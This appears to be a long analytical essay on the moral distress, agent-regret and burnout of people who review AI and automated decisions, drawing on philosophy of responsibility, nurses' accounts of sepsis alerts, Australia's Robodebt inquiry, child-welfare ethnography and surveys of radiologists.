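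The account also works less well when nobody is left to reconcile with. A driver who killed a man with no family would surely still have reason to feel worse than a passer-by, even though no one could absolve him. Wolf's account explains this case better, because the death is part of what he did whether or not anyone can forgive him. It is vaguer about what he should do, but it suits reviewers better, since many of them will never meet the people their decisions affect.

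### Taking responsibility without having been at fault

Enoch (2011), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, agrees with Williams that agent-regret is often appropriate but disagrees about what it reveals. Enoch distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. We are responsible for our own actions whether or not we accept it. We cannot become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves, whatever we say, because it is too far removed from anything we did. Other things fall between these two cases, such as the actions of our country or our young children, and the consequences of our actions that we don't control. According to Enoch, we are not responsible for these, but we can become responsible by taking responsibility, and sometimes we have a duty to.

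This makes the role of luck much less mysterious. Luck often determines what duties a person has. For example, someone who happens to be walking past a pond when a child falls in has a duty that nobody else has. If the driver's duty arises in a similar way, his agent-regret can be appropriate even though luck has not made him more blameworthy.

*Moral entanglement* (Goetze, 2021), however, distinguishes three senses of "taking responsibility": accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. A faultless reviewer who accepted fault would be saying something false. But the radiologist can commit to explaining to the patient what happened, and then do it, without claiming that she was negligent.

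Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, defends a stronger view, strict moral answerability. On this view the faultless driver is already responsible in one sense, because he owes an answer to the people he harmed. Kiener also argues that people have a power to take responsibility, much as they have a power to promise, by saying that they accept new obligations and thereby creating them.

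A reviewer who declares that she takes responsibility for a harm takes on duties to explain, apologise and follow up, but she does not thereby deserve blame or punishment. This is the reply to the objection that nobody can become blameworthy by declaration, because blame depends on whether the person was already at fault.

A more practical worry is that employers could exploit a reviewer's willingness to answer for a failure. When a conscientious reviewer volunteers, the managers and the software vendor may find it easier to stay silent. The best reply is to limit what she answers for. The radiologist can say what she saw on the scan and why she signed, but a patient who asks why the program left the scan unmarked, or why the hospital bought that program, needs an answer from someone else.

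Sussman objects that Enoch leaves out the self-reproach the driver actually feels. That may well be true, but Enoch's account still helps a reviewer who wonders what she ought to do next more than an accurate description of her state of mind would.

### Does a signature make the reviewer the author?

Unlike the lorry driver, the reviewer acts on a judgement that came partly from a machine. Often the output takes effect only once she signs, and her signature is then one of the causes of the outcome. But whether the decision is hers in a fuller sense depends on what she did before signing.

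Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), distinguishes endorsing an AI's conclusion as one's own judgement about a particular person from merely reporting it. She argues that someone who receives a life sentence, or is refused insurance cover for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a human who understands what it means for that person's life, even if the AI would have reached the same conclusion. She doubts that having a person check and sign the AI's output is enough, because reviewers under pressure to conform would seldom override it.

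By this standard the radiologist is an author of her report, because she read the scan herself and reached her own view. The benefits officer is a less clear case. If he checked the documents with this claimant in mind, he endorsed the flag, but if he matched fields against a list, he mostly passed it on. Either way, the claimant lost the same money and the officer helped cause the loss. Agent-regret requires only that he helped cause it, so it could be fitting in both cases, though an author also has her own failed judgement to regret.

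Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about another person ought not to leave us cold. If she is right, the reviewers who do the job as they should are likely to be the ones whom a bad outcome hurts most, which is an uncomfortable implication for employers. Her argument is about what the affected person deserves, though, and does not settle how much a reviewer should suffer afterwards. Even on the question of what that person deserves, it can be challenged, since some patients would gladly accept a less personal decision if it was more often correct.

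### How far opacity excuses

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, ask whether clinicians who use AI act voluntarily and can reasonably foresee the consequences. A clinician can in principle ignore the system, but a national body may have recommended it, the hospital may have paid for it, her insurer may expect her to use it, and the patient may have asked for it.

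Foresight is harder still. Developers market a system as able to find things clinicians cannot, then warn clinicians to catch its mistakes. A clinician harms the patient if she follows a wrong recommendation or rejects a right one. When she cannot inspect the system's reasoning, she may be unable to tell whether its recommendation is right. Smith and colleagues write that she is at fault in either case. This seems too strong, because by their own two conditions an error she could not have foreseen is not her fault, though others may blame her for it.

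Habli and colleagues describe a related dilemma. The clinician can take the time to form her own opinion, so that the AI adds little, or accept its advice blindly, which weakens both her control and her knowledge. They grant that she meets both conditions, control and knowledge, for the final choice, but she neither controls nor understands how the system reached its recommendation.

A model's opacity does not always excuse the person who relies on it. Smith and colleagues discuss a model, never used on patients, that predicted which people with pneumonia would die. It had learned that asthma lowered the risk, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients so intensively that more of them survived. A doctor who relied on it might send an asthmatic patient home. She could notice the problem without understanding the model, because she already knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.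 Smith and colleagues think that she and the developer could share responsibility for any resulting harm.

A reviewer can know that some outputs are wrong without knowing which ones. Smith and colleagues call these errors "foreseeably unforeseeable". In the earlier worked example, anyone with the error rates could predict the yearly number of misses, but nobody could say which cases they would be. This excuses the reviewer for an individual miss, but knowing the total creates duties, mainly for the people who set the workload and the alert threshold. The reviewer has smaller duties, such as reporting a pattern of errors that she notices. Doctors have always known that they would misdiagnose some patients, so AI makes this problem worse but didn't create it. Smith and colleagues concede that their argument loses force if AI systems become understandable to the clinicians who use them.

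### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap". He argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does, so nobody is responsible for some of the harm it causes. This idea could make a reviewer feel worse, because she may think that if nobody else is responsible, she has to take responsibility for all of the harm herself.

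Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues the opposite, that responsibility is abundant. Smith and colleagues likewise argue that developers meet both of their conditions for responsibility, because nobody forces developers to release the system, and they can foresee that it will sometimes give harmful advice and that clinicians will sometimes follow it. Habli and colleagues also want to include developers and safety engineers in judgements of accountability, but they think nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions for responsibility for the AI's decisions. They therefore think we should revise our idea of responsibility.

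When people review an AI system's decisions, the gap in responsibility looks narrow. Somebody chose the system, the time allowed per case and the alert threshold, and could have foreseen that these choices would let some errors through. Perhaps nobody is to blame for a particular error that no one could have predicted. Even then, the last person to handle the case is not to blame by default, and a reviewer who blames herself for that reason is judging herself too harshly.

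### Why "you followed the procedure" often fails to console

A manager who tells a reviewer "you followed the procedure" is answering an accusation. If a proper investigation supports the statement and the procedure was sound, it helps by giving her a reason to stop feeling guilty. But she may be thinking, "I signed the report, and he has cancer." That is not an accusation, and the manager's statement does not contradict it. Repeating the statement will not help much, since she already agrees with it.

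What else she has reason to feel depends on how the harm happened. If no feasible check would have caught the error, agent-regret is fitting but guilt is not. She should also be wary of resolving to act differently, because reporting every faint shadow would lead to needless biopsies.

If the harm came from a quota, the reviewer may reasonably be angry with whoever set it. She may also deserve to feel a little guilty if she could safely have said that the quota left too little time for each review but never did. But her silence was just as wrong in the years when no harm came to light, so the size of the latest harm is a poor guide to how guilty she should feel.

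When the rule itself is wrong, telling a reviewer that she followed the procedure is little consolation, because following it is how she took part in the harm. An employee who felt sick about pursuing people for debts under Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme was responding to a real wrong, whether or not she could have named the legal defect. In such a case, distress can be an accurate moral perception. A manager who reassures her that everything was in order is telling her something false, and may also talk her out of a complaint that the agency needs to hear.

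Distress can also mislead, since a terrible outcome can make a sound procedure look bad. A reviewer can check for this by imagining the same decision with a lucky outcome. The benefits officer, for example, could imagine that the wage record was correct. If he still thinks it wrong to stop someone's money before asking her about the record, the rule troubles him. If his unease disappears, the outcome was probably what troubled him, and agent-regret is a better description. The check is fallible because he cannot fully forget what happened, and figures on how often the rule harms people would be better evidence.

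Unlike the radiologist, who had control but lacked knowledge, a Polish job adviser whose manager prohibited overrides could know that a jobseeker's category was wrong and be unable to change it. The lack of control removes much of the adviser's blame, but she took part knowingly, which gives her a reason for distress that the radiologist doesn't have. Sussman describes a doctor who rightly leaves one patient waiting to treat several others, but who may still owe him an explanation and a willingness to listen to his anger. The adviser owes the jobseeker at least as much, including telling them that she disagrees with the category and anything she knows about how to challenge it. The doctor made the best choice available, but the adviser may only have an excuse, and its strength depends on how much refusing would have harmed her.

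## What do reviewers and frontline staff report?

No published study appears to have measured moral distress in people who reviewed an AI system's output and then learned that it had harmed someone. The direct evidence consists of one hospital survey that comes close to measuring this, a few remarks from design workshops, journalists' interviews with nurses, Australian welfare staff's testimony to a public inquiry, and an ethnography of child-welfare work. Nearly all of the people in these sources resemble the Polish job adviser, who could see that something was wrong but had no permitted way to change it, rather than the radiologist, who agreed with the software and learned of the harm months later.

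### The closest measurements

*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. The hospital was introducing software that gave patients colour-coded risk scores, reordered nurses' task lists and suggested text for records. The nurses answered ten questions about moral distress, adapted to include digital causes such as pressure to follow a system's recommendation against their own clinical judgement. They also rated how likely they were to override the software in eight imagined situations, including one in which a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk.

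Nurses with more moral distress reported a stronger intention to override the software. This held after the researchers allowed for workload, sleep, team climate and alert fatigue (ignoring alerts after seeing too many of them). Alert fatigue was the factor most strongly linked to intention to override. Nurses with high alert fatigue scored twice as high on that intention as those with low alert fatigue (18.9 against 9.4, on a scale from 8 to 40). About 42% of the high group thought they would probably leave their job within a year, compared with 13% of the low group. Moral distress statistically accounted for a third of the link between alert fatigue and intention to override, and for less of it where nurses felt safe speaking up.

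The nurses answered every question in one sitting, so the survey cannot show what caused what. Frequent poor alerts could plausibly put nurses under pressure to do pointless things, which distresses them until they want to ignore the software. But nurses who already distrust the software may find its alerts more tiring, and a short-staffed ward could produce the fatigue, the distress and the wish to leave all at once. The distress score also adds up all ten answers, so it does not isolate distress caused by AI. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training on any of the tools, and the hospital had no logs of how many alerts each nurse saw or overrode. None of the questionnaires was about patients who had come to harm.

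Clej and colleagues describe 27% of the nurses as over-trusting, 41% as balanced and 32% as resistant to AI. These labels are easy to misread, because the researchers grouped the nurses by measures of strain, such as fatigue, distress and poor sleep, and named the groups afterwards based on their answers to the questions about AI. The "over-trusting" nurses were under the least strain and, on average, were the least inclined to override the software, but the researchers did not test whether they trusted it more than it deserved.

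Participants in the workshops came closer to expressing guilt about their own decisions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), they checked marks that an AI had given to students' tests. One said that somebody had to be responsible for a grade and "we can't say it is the AI". Another had concentrated on tests that the AI gave full marks, which seemed the most efficient approach. Correcting these tests could only take points away, and the participant was left feeling bad that "I screwed them up".

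That reaction resembles agent-regret. If the AI had been too generous, the participant was right to lower the mark, but the student would have kept the points if nobody had checked. This is only one person's remark, but it suggests that reviewers can feel responsible for harming someone even when all they did was correct the AI. The benefits officer could feel the same way each time he found a payment that was too high.

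Nurses also worry about harm that has not happened yet. The *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of research on AI in nursing, cites a finding by Bodur and colleagues that unclear responsibility for AI errors is a primary source of anxiety for nurses. This anxiety is not quite moral distress, because a nurse can dread losing her licence over an AI error without believing she has taken part in anything wrong.

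### Two nurses and two sepsis alerts

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, used the term moral distress when she spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, retells her account of an alert that flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because she thought the algorithm had not taken his leukaemia into account. But she understood the hospital's rules to require nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after a flag. She would have needed a doctor's approval to override it, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong.

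So she drew his blood, which could expose him to infection and add to his bill, and the test came back negative. She was sure of the right course but unable to take it, and she described this to the newspaper as moral distress. Jameton's 1984 definition of the term is nearly the same.

UC Davis described the rules differently. It said it recommended the protocol but did not require it, that a nurse who strongly disagreed should use her clinical judgement and contact the doctor, and that nurses faced no discipline for an override unless it blatantly violated standards of care. Both accounts could be sincere. A written policy can allow overrides that are hard to make in practice, since a nurse has to find a doctor, argue the point, and live with the result if the patient does have sepsis.

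Her distress was real whether or not she understood the hospital's policy correctly, because her belief about the rules was enough to constrain her. If she had misunderstood the policy, the hospital could have helped a good deal by explaining it. Otherwise, only a change in the policy would have helped.

The protocol may have been sound even though the test was negative. In the earlier worked example, about six of every seven flags were false, yet a hospital could still sensibly test all seven patients to find the one with sepsis. Beebe may therefore have been right about her patient while the hospital was right about patients in general. Informing nurses better would not fully remove this conflict, because they would still sometimes have to do something they correctly believed was useless for the patient in front of them.

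Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, refused to give a patient intravenous fluids after the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The elderly woman had arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to start the fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could flood her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the order. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

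The alert may well have been correct; Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol prescribed in response. He still remembered how quickly the alert had become an order, and how his objection had then looked like defiance. He did not think anyone had acted in bad faith. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it.

Both stories describe pressure to comply, but neither ended in the harm that the nurse feared. Beebe's patient had an unnecessary blood test, and Hart's patient never got the fluids. If Hart had given in and the woman had died from fluid in her lungs, he would have followed both the protocol and a direct instruction while knowing that it was wrong. That would probably have been far worse for him than the argument he had, but we can't tell from his experience how much worse.

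Other nurses complain less about particular orders than about lost time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. That rate is low compared with the worked example, but hospital policy requires staff to check every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are in danger. If one of those patients deteriorates in the meantime, nobody is likely to trace the harm back to an alert about someone else. Kaiser Permanente said that it tests its systems rigorously and that care teams still make the decisions.

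In at least one case, the hospital's own evaluation supported the nurses' doubts. In 2023 UC Davis tried out the BioButton, a chest-worn sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe asked for a formal discussion before the rollout, and felt that managers saw nurses who raised questions as resistant to technology. She found the alerts vague, and says she often followed them up and found nothing. After about a year the hospital decided not to adopt the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

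### How common is the conflict?

National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The last two groups, who could not override it on their own authority, make up about 16% of all the nurses surveyed. The union campaigns on this issue, and nurses with a grievance may have been more willing to answer.

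The website Nurse.org asked about AI for the first time in its 2026 survey of nurses, and published the results in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*. Only 22% trusted AI tools to support safe patient care, while nearly 40% distrusted them and 39% were unsure. Among nurses who had some exposure to AI at work, 60% said their employer had not trained them adequately. Just 19% thought nurses had a meaningful say in which tools their workplace adopted.

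The low figure for trust is less alarming given that 68% of the nurses had not used AI at work in the previous month. Among those who had, 53% trusted it, compared with 12% of those who had not. Users may trust AI more because it works, because they have grown used to it, or because they were less suspicious to begin with. Only 15% of nurses in intensive care and 18% in emergency departments had used it, compared with 25% overall, and these are some of the places where a wrong output could do the most damage. Nurse.org does not give the number of respondents.

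Lansdowne, Sperling and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Perspectives on AI in Clinical Practice*, also found that most nurses in a large university-affiliated health system in the south-eastern United States had had little contact with either predictive or generative AI. Such surveys therefore mostly record what nurses expect of AI. They support the claim that a substantial minority have had to act, or felt they had to, against their judgement, but they can't show how many have done so and then seen a patient harmed as a result.

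### Robodebt: how averaging created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is much better documented. The Department of Human Services developed it to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, and it ran from 2015 to November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme's central method did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act.

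The method was income averaging. The law requires a claimant's income to be assessed for each fortnight, but the tax office held only the totals employers reported for longer periods. The department's system compared these totals with what people had declared and, if the figures differed, prompted them to explain online. If they didn't answer, couldn't explain the difference, or agreed with the tax figure, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights.

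Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefits. From January to June she has no work and claims income support. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The system spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in every fortnight when she was claiming. If that is more than she could earn before her benefit was reduced, the system finds an overpayment in all 13 of those fortnights, even though she declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

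According to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection made by the campaign group Self Employed Australia, compliance officers used to examine the file, talk to the recipient and get information from employers before deciding whether there was a debt. They had reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each financial year. The new scheme took in 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, roughly fourteen times as many per year. The predicted savings depended on handling most of them online with as little staff involvement as possible, so recipients now had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The system could add a 10% penalty automatically.

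Robodebt used record matching and division rather than AI in the current sense, and it had largely removed the human reviewer. Its procedure was also unlawful, unlike that of most systems people review. It is therefore most useful as evidence about cases where the rule is wrong, and provides relatively little evidence about cases where a reviewer acting in good faith misses an error.

People inside and outside the department saw the problem early. The table draws on the same extracts, the Royal Commission's summary, and *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023), which collects the warnings.

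| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | An acting director in the Department of Social Services wrote that averaging did not accord with the law | The proposal put to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging explicitly |
| 2015 | A pilot suggested that about 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate | The scheme expanded |
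| January 2017 | A long-serving worker told a journalist that the system was producing incorrect debts | The minister dictated a response within 15 minutes, which did not address incorrect debts |
| July 2017 | A barrister told a conference that averaging was unlawful | The department's general counsel sent a summary to its secretary, and the scheme continued |
| September 2019 | The solicitor-general advised that averaged tax data alone could not support a debt | In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income |

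The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after the scheme raised alleged debts against them.

### What Robodebt's staff saw

In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk about averaging. Macdonald quotes her as saying that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", which she considered a request to commit fraud. In January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary and most senior official, emailed staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. According to the Canberra Times, Taylor replied that Campbell was being misled. Senior officials met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired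 that July, convinced that nothing would change, and the scheme ran for more than two years after she left.

Taylor's experience fits even the narrow definition of moral distress. Her case is in some ways starker than that of a reviewer working with an opaque model, because she could see exactly how the system reached its answer and could explain to her superiors why it was wrong. The anonymous worker who went to a journalist in 2017 described the same constraint as an explicit rule that barred officers from checking the automated result against evidence the recipient or employer had already supplied. The department later introduced a manual check, which the Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

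Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, told the Commission that managers instructed staff to "just get it done", with no care for accuracy. She has since sued the Commonwealth over how it treated her. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reports her claim that when she objected to averaging in mid-2016, her team leader told her she could carry on with the work, ask for a transfer, or find a job outside the public service. She also alleges that managers scrutinised her work more heavily after she testified. She stopped working there in May 2023 and applied for incapacity payments. The Commonwealth denies that it received her concerns about the scheme's lawfulness, and her claims remain allegations.

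Taren Preston was a social worker in the department from 2005 to 2019 and returned from maternity leave after Robodebt had started. In *‘So sad, too bad’ response to robodebt impacts*, Bannister reports Preston's evidence that attitudes towards people with debts had changed noticeably, and that senior staff responded to concerns about them with "so sad, too bad". According to Riotact, she dealt with ten people in one day who were openly contemplating suicide because of a Robodebt notice.

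Preston's job was to help people after they received the notices, so she was not a reviewer. But her evidence closely fits moral injury in Shay's sense, a betrayal by those in authority. She was trying to keep people alive while her employer continued to send them the notices.

Some staff suffered trauma that can be explained without guilt or moral conflict. Eureka Street quotes a department employee who listened to several suicide attempts over the phone and was later diagnosed with PTSD. Hearing someone attempt suicide is traumatic even for a person who played no part in causing it. An employee who also believed that her department's unlawful debts had driven the caller to it could suffer from guilt as well as trauma, and treating only the fear might leave the guilt untouched.

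Macdonald notes that some of the anonymous public servants in the Commission's report felt silenced when they voiced concerns and eventually left the public service. According to SBS's *Centrelink worker gives passionate speech at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), Blake gave evidence about a colleague who eventually quit after a customer's suicide. This may be the closest the Robodebt testimony comes to describing distress after a specific harm. Blake also asked for a formal apology for the way staff had been treated.

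People at different levels viewed following the rules differently. The New Daily (2024) reports that many of those involved told a later conduct inquiry that they had behaved ethically because they followed the rules. The inquiry rejected this idea of ethics as too narrow, saying they should also have considered whether the program was sound and fair. Taylor could have made the same defence but evidently found no comfort in it, because she objected to the rule itself.

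Later findings may have changed how staff saw their own part in the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading others. Withnell misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015, while the two departments were preparing the proposal for cabinet. A compliance officer who had accepted the department's assurances in good faith could learn years later that the scheme rested partly on deception. She would have a new reason to feel betrayed, although her own conduct would look no worse and perhaps better.

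The testimony does not show what share of the department's staff were distressed. Nobody seems to have counted them or compared them with staff who worked on other debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) devoted part of its report to the effects on employees and recommended more social-worker support for both staff and recipients.

### Child welfare: working around the score

Child-welfare staff often have more room to act than Robodebt's compliance officers did. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2024) describes a two-year ethnography at an American child-welfare agency. Caseworkers there gathered information about families, entered it into several algorithmic tools, and had to use the results in critical decisions about children.

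When a score conflicted with their judgement, caseworkers sometimes changed the answers they entered into the tool. The agency used one assessment of a child's needs to help set payments to foster parents, though the assessment's designers had intended it for planning mental health care. Caseworkers who thought a family needed more money could adjust their answers until the total was high enough. Saxena and Guha also describe caseworkers doing a good deal of repair work, fixing processes that the tools had disrupted when they had no time to spare.

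A workaround like this may spare a caseworker some moral distress, because she gets the result she thinks is right. But she has exaggerated the child's difficulties in the record, and someone who relies on it later may place the child wrongly without breaking any rule. She has also taken on a responsibility that the agency doesn't know about, so if the placement goes badly, nobody can honestly tell her that she only followed the procedure.

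The ethnography also describes a simple tool that worked better, built around caseworkers' judgement and an understanding of trauma, though the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it well. The research examined how algorithms changed the work and the decisions, and it did not measure distress. It suggests that surveys of overrides could miss much of the conflict between staff and software, since caseworkers who have altered the inputs don't need to override the output.

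### Content moderation and military targeting

Injuries are better documented among content moderators than among any other group who work alongside automated decisions, but most of the evidence is about the effects of what they see. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay US$52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said viewing graphic material had damaged their mental health. A moderator who watches a video of a murder may develop PTSD even if removing it was plainly right and she never doubts it.

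Distress over decisions has a different cause from trauma over disturbing material. Under the rules, a moderator may have to leave up a post that she believes will get someone hurt, or remove a victim's own evidence of an atrocity. In *The Trauma Floor*, an account of a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, Arizona, Newton (2019) found both kinds of strain in one workplace. Moderators described trauma from the material, and they could also lose their jobs over a few errors a week. They feared disagreeing with the official answer, which might not be the morally right one. Skeadas and colleagues' analogy with moral injury applies to distress over decisions, so figures for trauma from disturbing images don't support it.

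Evidence about military AI is thinner and harder to check. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation in the Israeli magazine *+972*, Abraham (2024) interviewed Israeli intelligence officers about a system that they said marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing as a human apart from a "stamp of approval". Another said the machine's coldness had made the work easier. The Israeli military disputed the account. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

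If the officers' accounts are accurate, they complicate the evidence from the hospitals. A reviewer with almost no time or influence might feel acute distress, but might also feel very little, at least at first. Soldiers have described moral injury years after events that did not trouble them at the time. So if reviewers who approve everything do not complain, that is only weak evidence that they are well.

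### Who speaks, and when

In both the hospitals and the welfare offices, the person who objected usually knew something that the system had not used. Beebe knew about the leukaemia, Hart had seen the catheter, and Taylor had evidence on file that no debt existed. In each case, someone with more authority treated the output as a reason to act without considering that fact, or the worker believed they would. These workers seem to have been troubled more by seeing a relevant fact make no difference than by being overruled.

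The pattern comes partly from how such accounts reach the public. Journalists look for conflict, and inquiries call the people who wrote the emails. A reviewer who agreed with the software and later learned of a death has much less reason to come forward, because she would be describing her own part in it, perhaps during a lawsuit, and may owe the patient confidentiality. Compliance officers who thought averaging was fair, or disliked it and said nothing, are also nearly absent. The accounts therefore show that constraint is the cause of distress people are most able to talk about, but not that it is the most common cause among reviewers.

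Unions supplied several of the accounts. Beebe is a representative of the California Nurses Association, National Nurses United ran the survey of 1,042 nurses, and Australia's public-sector union spoke for many of the Robodebt staff. Unions have their own aims in disputes over staffing and technology, and they put forward members whose stories support those aims. Union protection may also allow a nurse to criticise her employer under her own name. Employers have interests too, and a statement that clinicians always have the final say doesn't cover what happens to a nurse who uses it on a night shift.

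Hindsight affects some of this evidence more than the rest. Taylor put her objections in writing in 2016, long before the government conceded that the scheme was unlawful, so they can't be a product of hindsight. By contrast, the union's national secretary told The Canberra Times in 2023 that every frontline worker she had spoken to thought it obvious from the first day that the system would not work. Some surely did, but people who know how something ended tend to remember being more certain than they were.

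A similar problem affects the hospital stories. If Beebe's patient had turned out to have sepsis, the alert would have been correct and she would have had no story to tell a newspaper. Nurses who were equally sure but turned out to be wrong are missing from the record. There may be many of them, because in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people made far more errors by rejecting good advice from an AI than by accepting bad advice. Those nurses would have been just as distressed at having to comply.

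## Does reviewing AI output cause burnout?

Beebe, Hart and Taylor each objected to a particular decision. A reviewer who agrees with the system all day could still burn out, because checking its output can be tiring or dull even when nobody is harmed. The most direct evidence is conflicting and comes from radiologists.

### Surveys of radiologists

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, surveyed 6,726 radiologists at Chinese hospitals between May and October 2023. The radiologists filled in the Maslach Burnout Inventory and reported how often they had used AI to interpret images in the past year. The researchers compared the 3,017 who answered "regularly" or "consistently" with those who answered "never" or "infrequently". They counted anyone who scored high on emotional exhaustion or depersonalisation as burnt out.

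By that measure, 42.9% of the AI users were burnt out, compared with 37.3% of the others. But the AI users also read more images, worked longer hours and were much more likely to work at large tertiary hospitals. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

Liu and colleagues therefore weighted the answers. They used each radiologist's characteristics to estimate how likely she was to use AI, and gave more weight to people whose answer was unexpected. Suppose a radiologist with a certain job, workload and education has a one-in-four chance of using AI. In the usual version of this method, she counts as four people if she does use it. A similar colleague who doesn't use it had a three-in-four chance of being a non-user, so he counts as one and a third. After weighting, AI users and non-users should look alike on everything the questionnaire recorded.

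| | AI users | Others | AI users, weighted | Others, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work at a tertiary hospital | 78.8% | 43.5% | 60.1% | 59.6% |
| Images read per day (median) | 131 | 100 | 120 | 112 |
| Hours worked per week (median) | 45 | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Burnt out | 42.9% | 37.3% | 40.9% | 38.6% |

Weighting removed more than half of the gap in burnout and left 2.3 percentage points. Even if AI caused all of that, it would account for burnout in only about one in 43 regular users, while 38.6% of the people who rarely or never used AI were also burnt out. After weighting, the AI users still read slightly more images and worked slightly longer, and these differences matter when the gap is so small.

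In the study's main result, the odds of burnout were 20% higher among radiologists who used AI (odds ratio 1.20, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.30). The odds are the number of people with burnout divided by the number without it. Burnout itself was only about 6% more common among AI users, not 20%, based on the weighted percentages. Those percentages alone would give an odds ratio of about 1.10. The published ratio is probably higher because the statistical model adjusted for further differences between the radiologists.

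Burnout was also more common among radiologists who used AI more often. Compared with those who seldom or never used it, the odds ratio for burnout was 1.17 for regular users and 1.39 for consistent users. Most of the difference was in emotional exhaustion. Depersonalisation was about equally common in the two main groups, but higher among consistent users.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between AI use and burnout was stronger among radiologists with heavy workloads and among those with low acceptance of AI, meaning less knowledge of it, confidence in it, or desire to use it. The evidence is better for acceptance. Among radiologists with low acceptance, the odds ratio was 1.55 for regular users and 2.50 for consistent users, compared with 1.10 and 1.30 among those with high acceptance. The results for workload are mixed. For regular users, the odds ratio was higher with a high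 workload (1.27) than with a low one (1.09), but for consistent users it was lower (1.60 compared with 1.73). The test for an interaction between AI use and high workload was not statistically significant.

These results can't show that AI use caused burnout, because the survey measured both only once, at the same time. Exhausted radiologists may turn to AI for help, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A growing backlog might also lead a hospital both to buy AI software and to overwork its staff. Weighting can't correct for factors the survey didn't measure, such as how well each department was led. Burnout rose with the frequency of AI use, which would be expected either if AI tired people or if the most tired people used it most.

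### Less burnout with longer use

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Burnout crisis in Chinese radiology*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They surveyed 522 radiologists and technicians at 68 Chinese public hospitals between February and July 2024, and found that those who had used AI for longer had slightly less burnout. The correlation was −0.112, so length of use accounted for only a little over 1% of the variation in burnout. Night shifts, weekly hours and satisfaction with salary also predicted burnout.

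Deng and colleagues recommend encouraging AI use to prevent burnout, but their correlation doesn't support that recommendation. Staff who hated the software may have stopped using it or left, and hospitals that adopted it early may be better places to work.

The two surveys may be compatible, since one measured how often people used AI and the other how long they had been using it. A new tool may be tiring at first and less so once people know where it tends to go wrong. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the link between AI use and burnout fades as radiologists gain experience.

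Parikh and Lexa (2026) reviewed the research in *Radiologist burnout* and found only these two studies that measured AI use and burnout directly with validated questions. They judged the evidence inconclusive and warned that Chinese hospitals may differ from others in the quality of reading they expect, their tolerance for error and the consequences for radiologists who make errors.

Parikh and Lexa looked at whether AI eases the known causes of burnout, such as heavy workloads, lack of control and isolation from colleagues. They thought that, on balance, the data did not show that it does. They cite a review of 48 studies on whether AI makes medical imaging more efficient. About two thirds of the studies that measured time reported a saving, but the reviewers found no significant reduction in time when they pooled the comparable studies. More than half of the 48 studies had a declared or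 potential conflict of interest.

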